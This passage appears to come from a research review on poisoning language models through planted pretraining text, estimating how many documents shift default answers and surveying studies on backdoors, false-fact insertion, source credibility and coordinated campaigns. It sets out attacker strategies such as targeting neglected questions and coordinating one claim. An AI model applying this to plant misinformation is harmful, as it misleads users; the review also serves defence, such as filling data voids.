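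They also found that traces remained of facts the model could no longer use. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact, it still retained a median of 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-probability. A tester who only read the model's replies would conclude that the claim was gone. It is still unknown whether a small amount of further training on the claim could bring it back, which is fairly important for campaigns that continue over several years.

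### When thousands of exposures achieve nothing

A model's learning of facts can switch on abruptly as their share of the training text rises, so a low dose may have almost no effect, even over a long campaign. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies with web text and trained a model with 70 million weights. The model memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, its accuracy was still close to zero after training was extended until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

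The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training tends to use it where it reduces prediction error the most. Memorising a person's birthplace helps only when that person comes up. If this happens too rarely, the same capacity reduces error more by improving predictions of ordinary web text. Once the frequency passes a certain point, memorising the biography reduces error more.

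Each biography in the extended run appeared about once every 170 million tokens, hundreds of times more often than OLMo-7B's learnability threshold requires. But the model in that run was a hundredth the size of OLMo-7B and had to store hundreds of thousands of other biographies. A number of exposures that is enough for one model can therefore be too few for another.

Gu and colleagues raised a 410-million-weight model's accuracy on a set of 1.28 million biographies from nearly zero to about 40% by training it on only 56% of them and repeating those more often. In another experiment, they added very short entries, containing only a name, birth date and occupation, to Wikipedia biographies. When these entries had 30% as many tokens as the original text, the model learned 20 times as many facts. Someone with a fixed token budget would therefore do better to repeat one claim in short documents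 than to spread the budget over fifty claims in long ones.

There may also be a slow period at the beginning of training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on similar biographies. The models quickly learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces are common, then made no progress on individual people for a long time. During this plateau, they were developing the mechanism for looking up a fact by name. The plateau disappeared when Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, which determine the earlier words it uses for each prediction. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, as on the real web.

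By the end of training, a model has lost most of the facts it encountered during the plateau. A large model has probably passed the plateau long before 170 billion tokens, which would be consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that effectivity doesn't improve after that point.

### Larger models, larger corpora and timing

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested the effect of corpus size. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, after removing matching documents. With the same number of copies, models of the same size memorised a text less well in the larger corpus. Competing evidence is unlikely to be the cause, since many of the texts were about made-up people. More unrelated text between the copies is enough to weaken their effect, so the number of copies does not reliably predict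 how well a model memorises a text when only the corpus grows.

This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents installed a backdoor in models of every size they tried. Their larger models trained on more text, but larger models also need fewer exposures per token of training. Gu and colleagues estimated that the frequency a biography needs is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15. By that rule, a model ten times as large could learn a biography 14 times rarer. If its corpus were also ten times as large, the number of copies it needed would fall by about 30%, which is close to constant over a tenfold range.

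The two effects may therefore have roughly cancelled out in the backdoor experiments. This is a conjecture, because a backdoor differs from a biography and Gu and colleagues worked with fairly small models. Researchers could test it by enlarging the corpus but not the model, which should make the model harder to poison with a fixed number of documents.

A document's effect also depends on when it appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained six 1B models with the inserted text confined to different phases of pretraining. They found that models could forget text that stopped appearing, so they recommend placing sensitive data early. Planted text would presumably be most effective near the end of training or at well-spaced intervals throughout. *When to Review* (2026) reports that in continued pretraining, models retain more old material when the review schedule adapts to how well they remember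 it than when the material is replayed uniformly. An outsider who keeps publishing for years can't count on such spacing, because pages may not appear in training in the order they were published.

A model does not necessarily learn a subject easily just because there is little competing evidence. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) followed models through continued pretraining on updated facts. The models briefly gained knowledge about entities that were common in the original pretraining data, then lost it. They learned little about rare entities and never acquired some facts about them. An attacker who fills a data void has less text to outweigh, but may first have to supply enough text for the model to learn anything about the subject.

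## Why thinly covered subjects are easier to move

Language models answer questions about well-documented subjects much more reliably than questions about obscure ones. If a default answer is based on only a few documents, a few hundred planted ones could plausibly outweigh them, although the difference in reliability doesn't prove that obscure subjects are easier to poison. Whether they are depends partly on how closely a model's answers track the number of documents supporting them.

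### Document counts and correct answers

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in two standard question sets. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. This method is crude. When they read one of the counted documents for each of 300 questions, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

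Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by comparing the models with human annotators, who could read the necessary background text. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst.

They also tested whether the documents cause the correct answers by retraining a model without them. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a filtered web corpus. Then they picked 100 questions at each level of coverage, deleted all the relevant documents (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents, while both models did poorly on questions that had had few. The second model also trained for fewer steps, which may explain a little of the drop, but the result is good evidence that the documents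 themselves produce the correct answers.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used a measure that is easier to obtain, the number of monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. Its 14,000 questions covered subjects of widely varying popularity. A version of GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo, with just 6 billion weights, answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly. Larger models did better mostly on popular subjects.

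Those models are old, and current ones can probably answer many more questions about rare facts. But the relationship has held up in newer work, including the strong correlation between frequency and recall in OLMo-7B. Liu and colleagues also looked for the document count that best separated the facts OLMo-7B recalled from those it didn't. For English it was 108, which correctly classified 82% of their 1,197 facts.

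A subject that is thinly covered in one corpus is usually thinly covered in others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. An attacker, or a company that wants to know where it is exposed, could therefore search an openly published corpus to find subjects that are probably also thinly covered in a secret one.

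### A simple frequency model

These studies measured whether models gave correct answers, and none of them planted a rival claim. To get from there to a dose, one can assume that a model's answers reproduce the frequencies in its training text. The planted claim's share of the probability is then

share = (w × P) ÷ (w × P + C)

Here P is the number of planted documents, C is the number of documents that support any other answer to the same question, and w is the weight of a planted document relative to an ordinary one. w might be above 1 if planted documents are unusually long or in a form that models learn from easily. The table shows the result for 200 planted documents.

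| Competing documents | Share if w = 1 | Share if w = 5 | Planted documents for an even split (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 20 | 91% | 98% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 9% | 33% | 2,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 200,000 |

The same 200 documents largely determine the answer in the second row and barely affect it in the fourth. Better documents make the most difference in the middle, where the outcome is uncertain. Corpus size affects the result only through C.

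This is an idealisation, and it leaves out a lot:

- A minimum number of exposures. Chang and colleagues' estimates imply that a claim has to appear about 350 times in a 32-trillion-token corpus for its gains to accumulate. In a corpus of that size, 200 planted documents might achieve nothing even without competition.
- Timing. The formula gives a document from the first day of training the same weight as one from the last.
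- Guesses. A model can produce a likely answer about a subject that no document covers. Mallen and colleagues found that models could exploit clues in people's names to guess their nationality, and often answered "red" when asked for the colour of something.
- Refusals. Post-training can teach an assistant to reply that it doesn't know, and the formula has no place for that reply.
- Differences between sources. A single average weight can't represent a mixture of forum posts, news reports and encyclopedia articles.

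### From a new product to a famous fact

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) groups the reasons a subject can be thinly covered into language, culture, specialist field and date. The formula's predictions vary considerably between subjects, and some of its omissions matter more for some subjects than for others.

A new product is the extreme case. Guerra and colleagues open their paper with "Ulvexa", an imaginary supplement whose promoter chose the name because nothing online mentioned it. C is zero until somebody else writes about Ulvexa, but only for questions that name the product. If a parent asks which supplements are safe for children, the planted pages compete with everything else written about children's supplements. Guerra and colleagues likewise tested only prompts that contained the attacker's terms or framing, and assumed that someone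 had already persuaded the user to look into them.

A void caused by breaking news may close before it can affect a model's weights. Guerra and colleagues recount that after the 2017 shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, false claims blaming left-wing groups were online before any official information. A search engine had little else to show that day, but a training corpus collected a year later would also contain the reporting that followed. A void around an invented name can last for as long as nobody else writes about it.

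Competing evidence about a niche company is easy to overestimate. Suppose 2,000 pages mention a small pump manufacturer, but most are directory listings and only 20 discuss whether the pumps leak. For a question about leaks, C is 20, and 200 planted reviews would have a 91% share of the evidence.

The training data may contain no relevant documents about an obscure person. The model's default answer is then a guess from general patterns, such as the occupations common among people with similar names. This guess is probably easier to displace with planted text than a learned fact, since no document ties it to that person. Text about namesakes could make it harder.

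Small languages usually have less competing text, so the formula gives the same number of planted documents a larger share. This is one reason to pay attention to state media in those languages. But a model may also need more text to learn a fact in them. In a mostly English corpus, Liu and colleagues' cut-off was 108 documents for English, 483 for Greek and 3,485 for Arabic.

English text can also make a model's answers in a small language harder to change. OLMo-7B recalled many facts in other languages despite seeing few documents about them in those languages, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English. This transfer worked mainly for names and for questions with a short list of possible answers, such as which continent a place is on. A claim planted in Greek would therefore face some competition from English text if it were about France, but probably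 not if it were about a Greek village councillor.

For a famous fact, such as the capital of France, C could easily be 200,000 or more. Under the formula, 200 planted documents would then have a share of at most 0.1%, and a tester would need thousands of replies to notice their effect.

### An unknown name or an unanswered question

The formula treats two different kinds of void alike. C is zero when nobody has written about an entity, and also when the entity is famous but nobody has answered a particular question about it.

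Some evidence supports ignoring how famous a subject is. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning a question's subject alone no longer predicted accuracy when the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Decades of writing about HP may therefore do little to help a model answer a question about how one discontinued printer handles thick envelopes.

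Fame affects whether a chatbot attempts an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemma 2 models the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many separate components, and found some components that were active almost only on known names and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. The same components distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. For example, the known-name component was active on "Michael Jordan", and the unknown-name component was active on "Michael Joordan".

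They then manipulated these components in the chat versions of the models and asked 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-name component in the smallest model, it declined to answer almost every time. When they altered the weights so that the model couldn't use this component, it refused much less often. Strengthening the known-name component led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The researchers had found the components in the base model, so post-training apparently reused a distinction that was already there.

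A planted claim about Ulvexa would therefore compete with "I don't know", even if no other document mentions the supplement. The preference score doesn't measure this resistance, because it doesn't let the model decline. An attacker has to plant enough text to make the name familiar and to teach the claim. The same documents might do both, and the assistant could then go from refusing to confidently repeating the planted claim. Ferrando and colleagues didn't measure how many documents it takes to make a name familiar, so we don't know how large this obstacle is.

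A neglected question about a famous entity seems a more attractive target than a little-known entity. The assistant is less likely to decline to answer because the name is familiar, and hardly any text contradicts the planted answer. Earlier evidence that models learn little about rare entities during continued pretraining supports this. For example, a rival printer maker might have more success targeting a neglected question about HP than an invented brand. General text about HP could still influence the answer, though. If thousands of reviews complain that its printers jam, a model might infer that they also jam on thick envelopes.

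### How surprising claims spread

Planted text can also change answers to questions that it doesn't address. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts, many of them absurd, that each contained one of 12 keywords. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model was more likely to give "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

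They trained a separate copy of the model on each text and calculated how much more probable the keyword had become in unrelated prompts on the same theme:

spread = average of [p(keyword | unrelated prompt) after training ÷ p(keyword | unrelated prompt) before training]

The best predictor of a keyword's spread was the probability the model gave it in the original text before training on that text. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to spread, and those above that mostly didn't. The pattern appeared in three model families. It was clear after three presentations of a text, even with 20 training steps between them.

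To test whether surprise causes the spread, Sun and colleagues took 48 of the texts whose keywords had spread most to unrelated prompts and added steps leading up to each keyword to make it less surprising. Spread fell by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, but the models still learned the original text. This is a strong test because the keywords and the unrelated prompts stayed the same. The mechanism remains unexplained. Keywords spread more as the model memorised the text better in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

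Before training, a model assigns a low probability to nearly any specific claim about a thinly covered subject. A text stating that an unknown brand makes the best office printer could therefore make that brand more likely to come up in answers about scanners or copiers. However, the experiment was far more concentrated than pretraining, since each inserted text was one of only eight in its batch. It also measured spillover rather than how easily a model learns the claim itself. A surprising claim could spill over into many other answers and still take as much text to learn as any other claim.

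### When famous facts give way

The frequency model predicts that a language model's answers about famous facts are almost impossible to change, but some experiments contradict it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight already trained models on text that included 1,000 false statements for each targeted country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models then gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8–100% of direct tests. If the original corpora contained 200,000 documents naming the true capital, the formula would give the false one a share of 0.5%.

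The most likely explanation is timing and concentration. The false statements came close together after all the original pretraining, and the added statements about each targeted capital were all false. To fit this result, the formula would have to count each late statement as at least 200 ordinary documents just to reach an even split. An outsider can't normally arrange such a schedule. But developers sometimes continue pretraining models on recent text, and a campaign that happened to supply much of the recent text on a famous subject might have an effect far out of proportion to its size.

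The change was also narrower than the direct tests suggest. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models yes/no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities, and used a fixed rule to choose among eight cities based on the answers. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements. The models evidently retained much of what they had learned about the real capitals.

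Churina and colleagues also used continued pretraining, and found that familiar facts shifted more than specialised ones. Their result and Tian and Rizoiu's are hard to reconcile with a general rule that obscure subjects are easier to move. The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that a thinly covered subject has less text for the attacker to outweigh when planted and competing text are mixed throughout pretraining. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to plant the same number of documents on subjects with known but very different amounts of competing text.

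### Filling the void first

If the frequency model is roughly right, the obvious defence is to publish reliable answers before someone else plants false ones. Rearranging the formula gives the number of planted documents needed for a chosen share:

P = C × share ÷ [w × (1 − share)]

When w is 1, an attacker needs as many documents as there are competing ones for an even split, and nine times as many for a 90% share. Our pump manufacturer had 20 documents that discussed leaks, so the attacker needed 20 or 180. If independent testers and customers add another 480, the attacker needs 500 or 4,500. The first reliable documents make the largest proportional difference. Adding 20 to the pump manufacturer's original 20 would double the number the attacker needs, but the same addition would have no noticeable effect for the capital of France.

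The added text has to answer the question. Two-thirds of the documents Kandpal and colleagues checked mentioned both the subject and the answer but did not give enough information to connect them. Another directory listing would not help a model answer a question about leaks, but a test report, a repair guide and a page of customer questions might. Varied wording should help for the same reasons it helps an attacker.

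Being first matters because a page that goes online after the developers' last crawl comes too late for that model. Within a single training run, older pages have no automatic advantage over newer ones. Later training may also correct a model only partly. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their poisoned models on true statements, the direct answers recovered, but the decisions based on those facts did not.

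Nobody can answer every question about a subject in advance, so it makes sense to begin with the ones that customers, patients or voters already ask. Ideally, independent reviewers and reference works would provide the answers, because a company that fills the void with its own marketing also sets the default answer. But subjects are usually thinly covered because few independent people had reason to write about them.

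## Which claim wins when training documents disagree

Under the frequency model, the claim that appears in the most documents wins, whether or not it is true. Training could conceivably do better, because a true claim tends to agree with a lot of other text, while a false one is more likely to contradict it. A model that learned this difference would be harder to poison. When documents disagree, the winner might therefore be the most common claim, the true one, or the one that fits best with the rest of the corpus. On the real web these are usually the same claim, so researchers have to build artificial corpora to test the three possibilities separately.

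### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Krestnikov did this with mathematics. The main corpora each contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% share and all possible wrong solutions together the other 50%. A higher share for the correct solution would mean that training favoured the truth.

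In one corpus the errors were random, so the mistake in one problem was no guide to the mistake in the next. In another, every error came from a false rule applied consistently to all problems of the same type. Models of four sizes gave the correct solution these shares of the probability:

| Weights in the model | Against random errors | Against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
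| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The 59.0% result appears reliable, since a second corpus with a different problem generator produced 59.4%. When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. The result fell slightly below 50%, at least partly because the false solutions were shorter.

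The figures for small models against random errors are low partly because these models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. In a related test, the smallest model gave about a third of the probability to such solutions even after training on a corpus with no errors. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, tested on new problems, showed the same contrast as the 86-million-weight model. The correct solution received 54.5–56.8% of the probability against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against a consistent rule.

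The consistent errors did equally well in ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs so that, for example, France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. After training on equal amounts of true and altered text, models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 46–49% of pairs.

Frequency strongly affected which solution the model preferred. When the consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. Random errors had less effect, even in large numbers. When they outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the model still gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

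Someone trying to change a default answer repeats one claim, so planted text resembles a consistent rule more than random errors. Mathematical examples may also overstate the advantage of true claims, because correct solutions follow from rules that a model can learn, which makes them easier to predict than random mistakes. No such rule predicts a pump manufacturer's founding year, so a model has to memorise the true year just as it would a false one. Truth probably has even less of an advantage for facts of this kind.

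### The withdrawn compression explanation

Krestnikov originally explained the results by compression. Predicting text well amounts to encoding it in few bits. Correct solutions all follow from a short set of rules, and so do errors that come from one false rule, but a model has to store random errors one by one. On this account, training favours whichever set of answers has the shorter description, so a false rule should do worse the longer its description is.

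To test the prediction, Krestnikov replaced the product a × b in arithmetic problems with

a × b + T[|a| mod L]

where T is a table of L fixed numbers, and the remainder after dividing |a| by L determines which of them to add. With L = 1 the rule always adds the same number, and with L = 64 a model has to store 64 numbers to apply it.

As L rose from 1 to 64, the correct solution's share against the one wrong solution in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, as the compression explanation predicts. But its share against all the wrong solutions that the table could produce fell from 55.6% to 51.3%, and Krestnikov withdrew the explanation. The models had not fully learned the longer tables, so they spread their probability over several wrong solutions, which made each one look weak on its own.

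The L = 1 result is also an exception to the main finding, so consistency is evidently not always enough for a false claim to match the correct one. Adding the same number every time is a consistent false rule, yet the correct solution held 55.6% in the 86-million-weight model and 62.6% in the smallest one. The rule altered only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no explanation for why it did worse.

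Predictability may be a better guide to which claim wins. For the larger models, Krestnikov let the last digit of one number in the problem determine which error appeared, a pattern that the models could learn. The correct solution's share then fell to 43–45%. It was still more probable than the error that the pattern selected (65% to 35% in one model), so the models may have just assigned less probability to correct arithmetic in general.

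### New false statements against old knowledge

Krestnikov's models were trained from scratch, whereas a developer who continues pretraining starts with a model that has already learned the usual answers. Churina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mixtures of true and false statements about 52 facts. Both true and false statements appeared in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers, so the models could not use style to tell which were true.

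The planted answer became more common as the proportion of false statements rose. The last column of this table roughly estimates the results if the replies simply matched the new text and 30% were ambiguous, the middle of the range Churina and colleagues typically found.

| False statements in the new text | Replies giving the planted answer | Expected from frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7% |
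| 50% | 27–33% | 35% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, at most about 64% | 63% or 70% |

The models gave the planted answers about as often as frequency predicts, and slightly less often in the lower rows. Their earlier knowledge therefore seems to have given the true answers only a modest advantage over the new text. This is an inference, and the close match may be partly accidental.

One reason for caution is that the model's preferences on individual facts stayed level over many checkpoints and then flipped abruptly to the false answer. The average preference for false answers across many facts can rise in proportion to the amount of false text even if the preference on each fact flips all at once. When all the new text was false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or at most a million tokens at the batch size used. If pretraining behaves similarly, a campaign could have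 no visible effect on one version of a chatbot and a large effect on the next.

The effect also varied by question, with the same few among the most resistant and another few among the most susceptible across several model sizes, learning rates and proportions of false text. The average flip rate is therefore a poor predictor for any particular claim. Familiar facts shifted more than specialised ones, but with only 52 facts it is hard to say why.

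The biggest limitation is that the new text contained only statements about the tested facts. A 10% false ratio here means that a tenth of the text on a question was false, which is far less planted text than 10% of a real corpus would be. Such narrow training also damaged the models. Early on, a model asked to justify a false answer wrote fluent nonsense, such as the claim that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the justifications broke down into repetition and fragments.

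### Fit with what the model already learned

A false claim may be easier to plant if it doesn't contradict much else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model, on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of 24 false claims, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from believable ones, such as that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival league, to absurd ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

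The probability that the model gave to the false version before this training predicted how well the claim took hold, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. A plausible false claim usually survived when the researchers told the model to reason from first principles or had a second model argue against the claim. Absurd claims were less robust. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a passage that stated it.

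Fit with other knowledge therefore gives some protection, but mostly against claims that few attackers would bother to plant. For example, the claim that HP makes more reliable printers than Epson conflicts with nothing in physics or history, so probably little besides documents about printers would contradict it.

The planted documents also need to be consistent with one another. Slocum and colleagues began with documents that contradicted the intended story in places and mentioned the false claim only vaguely. Revising them to agree with the story, or to restate the claim directly, made the training much more effective, while making them look more realistic helped far less.

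### Why a model might track reliability

Next-token prediction doesn't directly reward a model for being right, but it could still lead the model to track which documents are reliable. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely than usual right after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

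The evidence for clustering comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were marked as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support because an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place also contains a "false" event, so the figure doesn't measure misinformation.

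They then trained small models on pairs of statements, each linking a subject to an attribute, as in a country and its capital. In a proportion ρ of the pairs both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. Suppose a model has memorised the correct attributes and can tell from the first statement whether the pair is reliable. With a very large set of possible attributes, it saves this many bits on average when predicting the second:

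H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The saving is greatest, at one bit, when half the pairs are correct. When 99% are correct it is only 0.08 bits, but that was enough for the models to learn to distinguish true pairs from false ones. They memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. After around 7,500, their internal states began to separate the two kinds of pair, and the models became less confident of the correct attribute whenever the first statement was false.

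Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model trained on ordinary text, behaved consistently with this, assigning the correct answer a probability about 4.6 times lower after false sentences than after true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues do not claim that it uses the same mechanism as their small models.

If pretraining teaches models to track reliability, a model could learn to continue text from a conspiracy site in the site's style while still giving a different answer by default. But this would not protect against every planted document. In the small models, the "true" attribute was the more frequent one, so a model would treat a falsehood as true if it appeared more often than the truth. A page that is accurate about everything except the planted claim would also look reliable. Both points are inferences, because the experiments did not test how planted text changes default answers.

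### Learning which sources to rely on

Developers usually pretrain models on text without any record of its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for how well models judge sources, points out that a model can then tell sources apart mainly by superficial stylistic features. Two sets of experiments suggest that models can learn to use such features, at least to a limited extent.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions of those aliases, such as that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while those with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions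 with both tags, all correct and without accompanying questions. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the previously reliable tag.

The difference was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion weights. It weakened as batches grew, so it may be weaker in pretraining, which uses large batches. On one test, definitions with a new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why. They offer two possible mechanisms for the main effect but no firm explanation.

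An attacker might be able to exploit this kind of learning. In a further experiment, the reliable tag was right 95% of the time instead of always, and the model absorbed that tag's occasional false definitions more than it absorbed true ones from the unreliable tag. By analogy, a false sentence in a normally accurate reference work might influence a model more than the same sentence on a disreputable site. However, the tags were artificial, and nobody has shown this effect with real websites.

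In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested how writing style affects which facts a model prefers. They trained Llama 2 7B on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. Five texts in one style gave one set of facts, and five in another style gave a different set. The preference score for facts in newspaper style was 63.9% against facts written like a novel and 60.7% against facts written like social media posts. Facts in correctly spelled text scored 59.5% against those in poorly spelled text. Newspaper style kept its lead over novels even when the test sentences were written like a novel, so a match between training and test styles did not cause the result.

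Li and colleagues suspected that such preferences come from agreement with other text. They made up two groups of newspapers and attributed each biography to one of them. For some people, they added biographies in a neutral style that backed one group's facts or the other's. For others, the model had just one biography from each group. When nine out of ten neutral biographies backed the first group, the model also tended to favour that group's facts about the people who had no neutral biographies. When the neutral biographies backed both groups equally, it had almost no preference.

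Li and colleagues could also undo the model's preference for newspaper style. The preference vanished when neutral biographies backed newspapers and novels equally, and reversed when nine out of ten backed the novels. A source's advantage therefore seems to depend partly on how often other documents agree with it. An attacker with enough neutral-looking pages could in principle raise the influence of a favoured outlet as well as a particular claim. But Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a small synthetic dataset and did not run the equivalent experiment in pretraining.

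### Credible names and explicit warnings

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their synthetic documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. The choice of source made no clear difference, which suggests that models may not weigh sources as people do. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also changed the documents in other ways.

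This doesn't necessarily conflict with the preference for newspaper style. In that experiment, half the new documents contradicted the other half, so a small advantage could determine which claim won. The documents about each of the 24 false claims all agreed with one another, so there was no near-even split in which a credible name could make the difference.

Slocum and colleagues added a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The model could recognise that the documents were false when asked directly, but training on them still instilled plausible claims about as well as it did without the notice. The notice reduced the effect only for absurd claims.

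Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that fine-tuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false can lead it to treat the claim as true. According to a news report on the research, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this persisted when the documents repeated the warning many times or attributed the claim to a debunked conspiracy website. One of the six false claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a 100-metre gold medal. Adding a specific correction, such as that Noah Lyles won, worked better than a warning alone, but the models still endorsed the false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

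A fact-check that repeats a false claim to deny it could therefore give a model more training on that claim. This is a guess about pretraining, where other documents would supply the right answer and the warnings would be far less uniform. Still, it seems sensible for people filling a data void to state the correct answer directly and say little about the false one.

### Repetition overturns credibility in prompts

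A model can at least compare conflicting documents side by side when they are in its prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or company. The models generally favoured tables attributed to a government agency over those attributed to a newspaper, and favoured both over tables attributed to a private individual or social media user.

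Showing the social media user's table twice overturned the models' preference for the government and moved the result by an average of 30 percentage points, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. When the researchers instead named two users above a single copy, the result moved by an average of only 6 points and the models still favoured the government.

This experiment shows that a model can distinguish credible sources from weak ones and still give the answer that appears more often. It did not change the models' weights, so it is only an analogy for training.

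### What coordination gains

The largest benefit of coordination is probably that it concentrates false documents on one answer. Suppose 20 documents correctly name a pump manufacturer's founder. Under the frequency model, 20 planted documents that all give the same wrong name would match them. If the errors were instead spread evenly over 12 wrong names, it would take 240 documents for any of those names to match the true one. A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer could therefore be right even if more than 90% of the documents were wrong.

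The advantage Krestnikov measured against random errors is small by comparison. With a 59–41 split, each correct document counted as much as about 1.4 wrong ones. If that figure applied to founders' names, which is doubtful, scattered errors would need about 350 documents instead of 240. Coordinated errors would still need only about 20, because the correct answer had no advantage over most consistent errors.

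Coordination may help an attacker in other ways that are harder to measure. Planted documents that agree could make their sources look more reliable, as the neutral biographies did for Li and colleagues' invented newspapers. They can also supply supporting details that make a claim fit better with what the model learned elsewhere. The documents need to agree only on the claim, and their wording can vary freely. All of this is inferred from experiments with small models, fine-tuning and artificial text. None of these experiments planted equal amounts of coordinated and scattered falsehood in a realistic pretraining corpus and compared the default answers.

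How much a campaign gains by adding text also depends on how divided the competing evidence is. If customers recommend a dozen different printer brands, a campaign can make one brand the most common recommendation with a fairly small share of the text. If a question has one well-documented answer, such as who founded a company, accurate writers all give the same name without coordinating, so a campaign for a false answer has to outnumber all of them.

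## How many documents experiments have needed

Comparing the number of documents on each side gives only a rough idea of how many an attacker needs. Several research groups have measured this directly by training models on planted text. They used between a few hundred documents and the equivalent of about two million. Much of that range comes from differences in what they wanted the model to do and how they checked whether it did.

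### A hundred comparisons in one corpus

Zhang and colleagues ran the first test of whether text planted in pretraining could change a model's default answers even after post-training. They trained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, of which the attacker controlled 0.1%, or 100 million. Some of the planted chats covered 50 pairs of rival products and favoured one of each pair, picked at random. The others covered 50 factual comparisons, which the assistant always got wrong, saying, for example, that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

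After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than the clean ones did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues show the increases only in bar charts without exact figures, but the axes end at 25 percentage points, so no increase was larger than that. They saw no clear effect of model size. The 7B model also gave a planted answer in its own words. When they asked it whether Texas is larger than California, it replied that Texas is slightly smaller, at 121,500 square miles to California's 126,500. The real areas are about 269,000 and 164,000 square miles.

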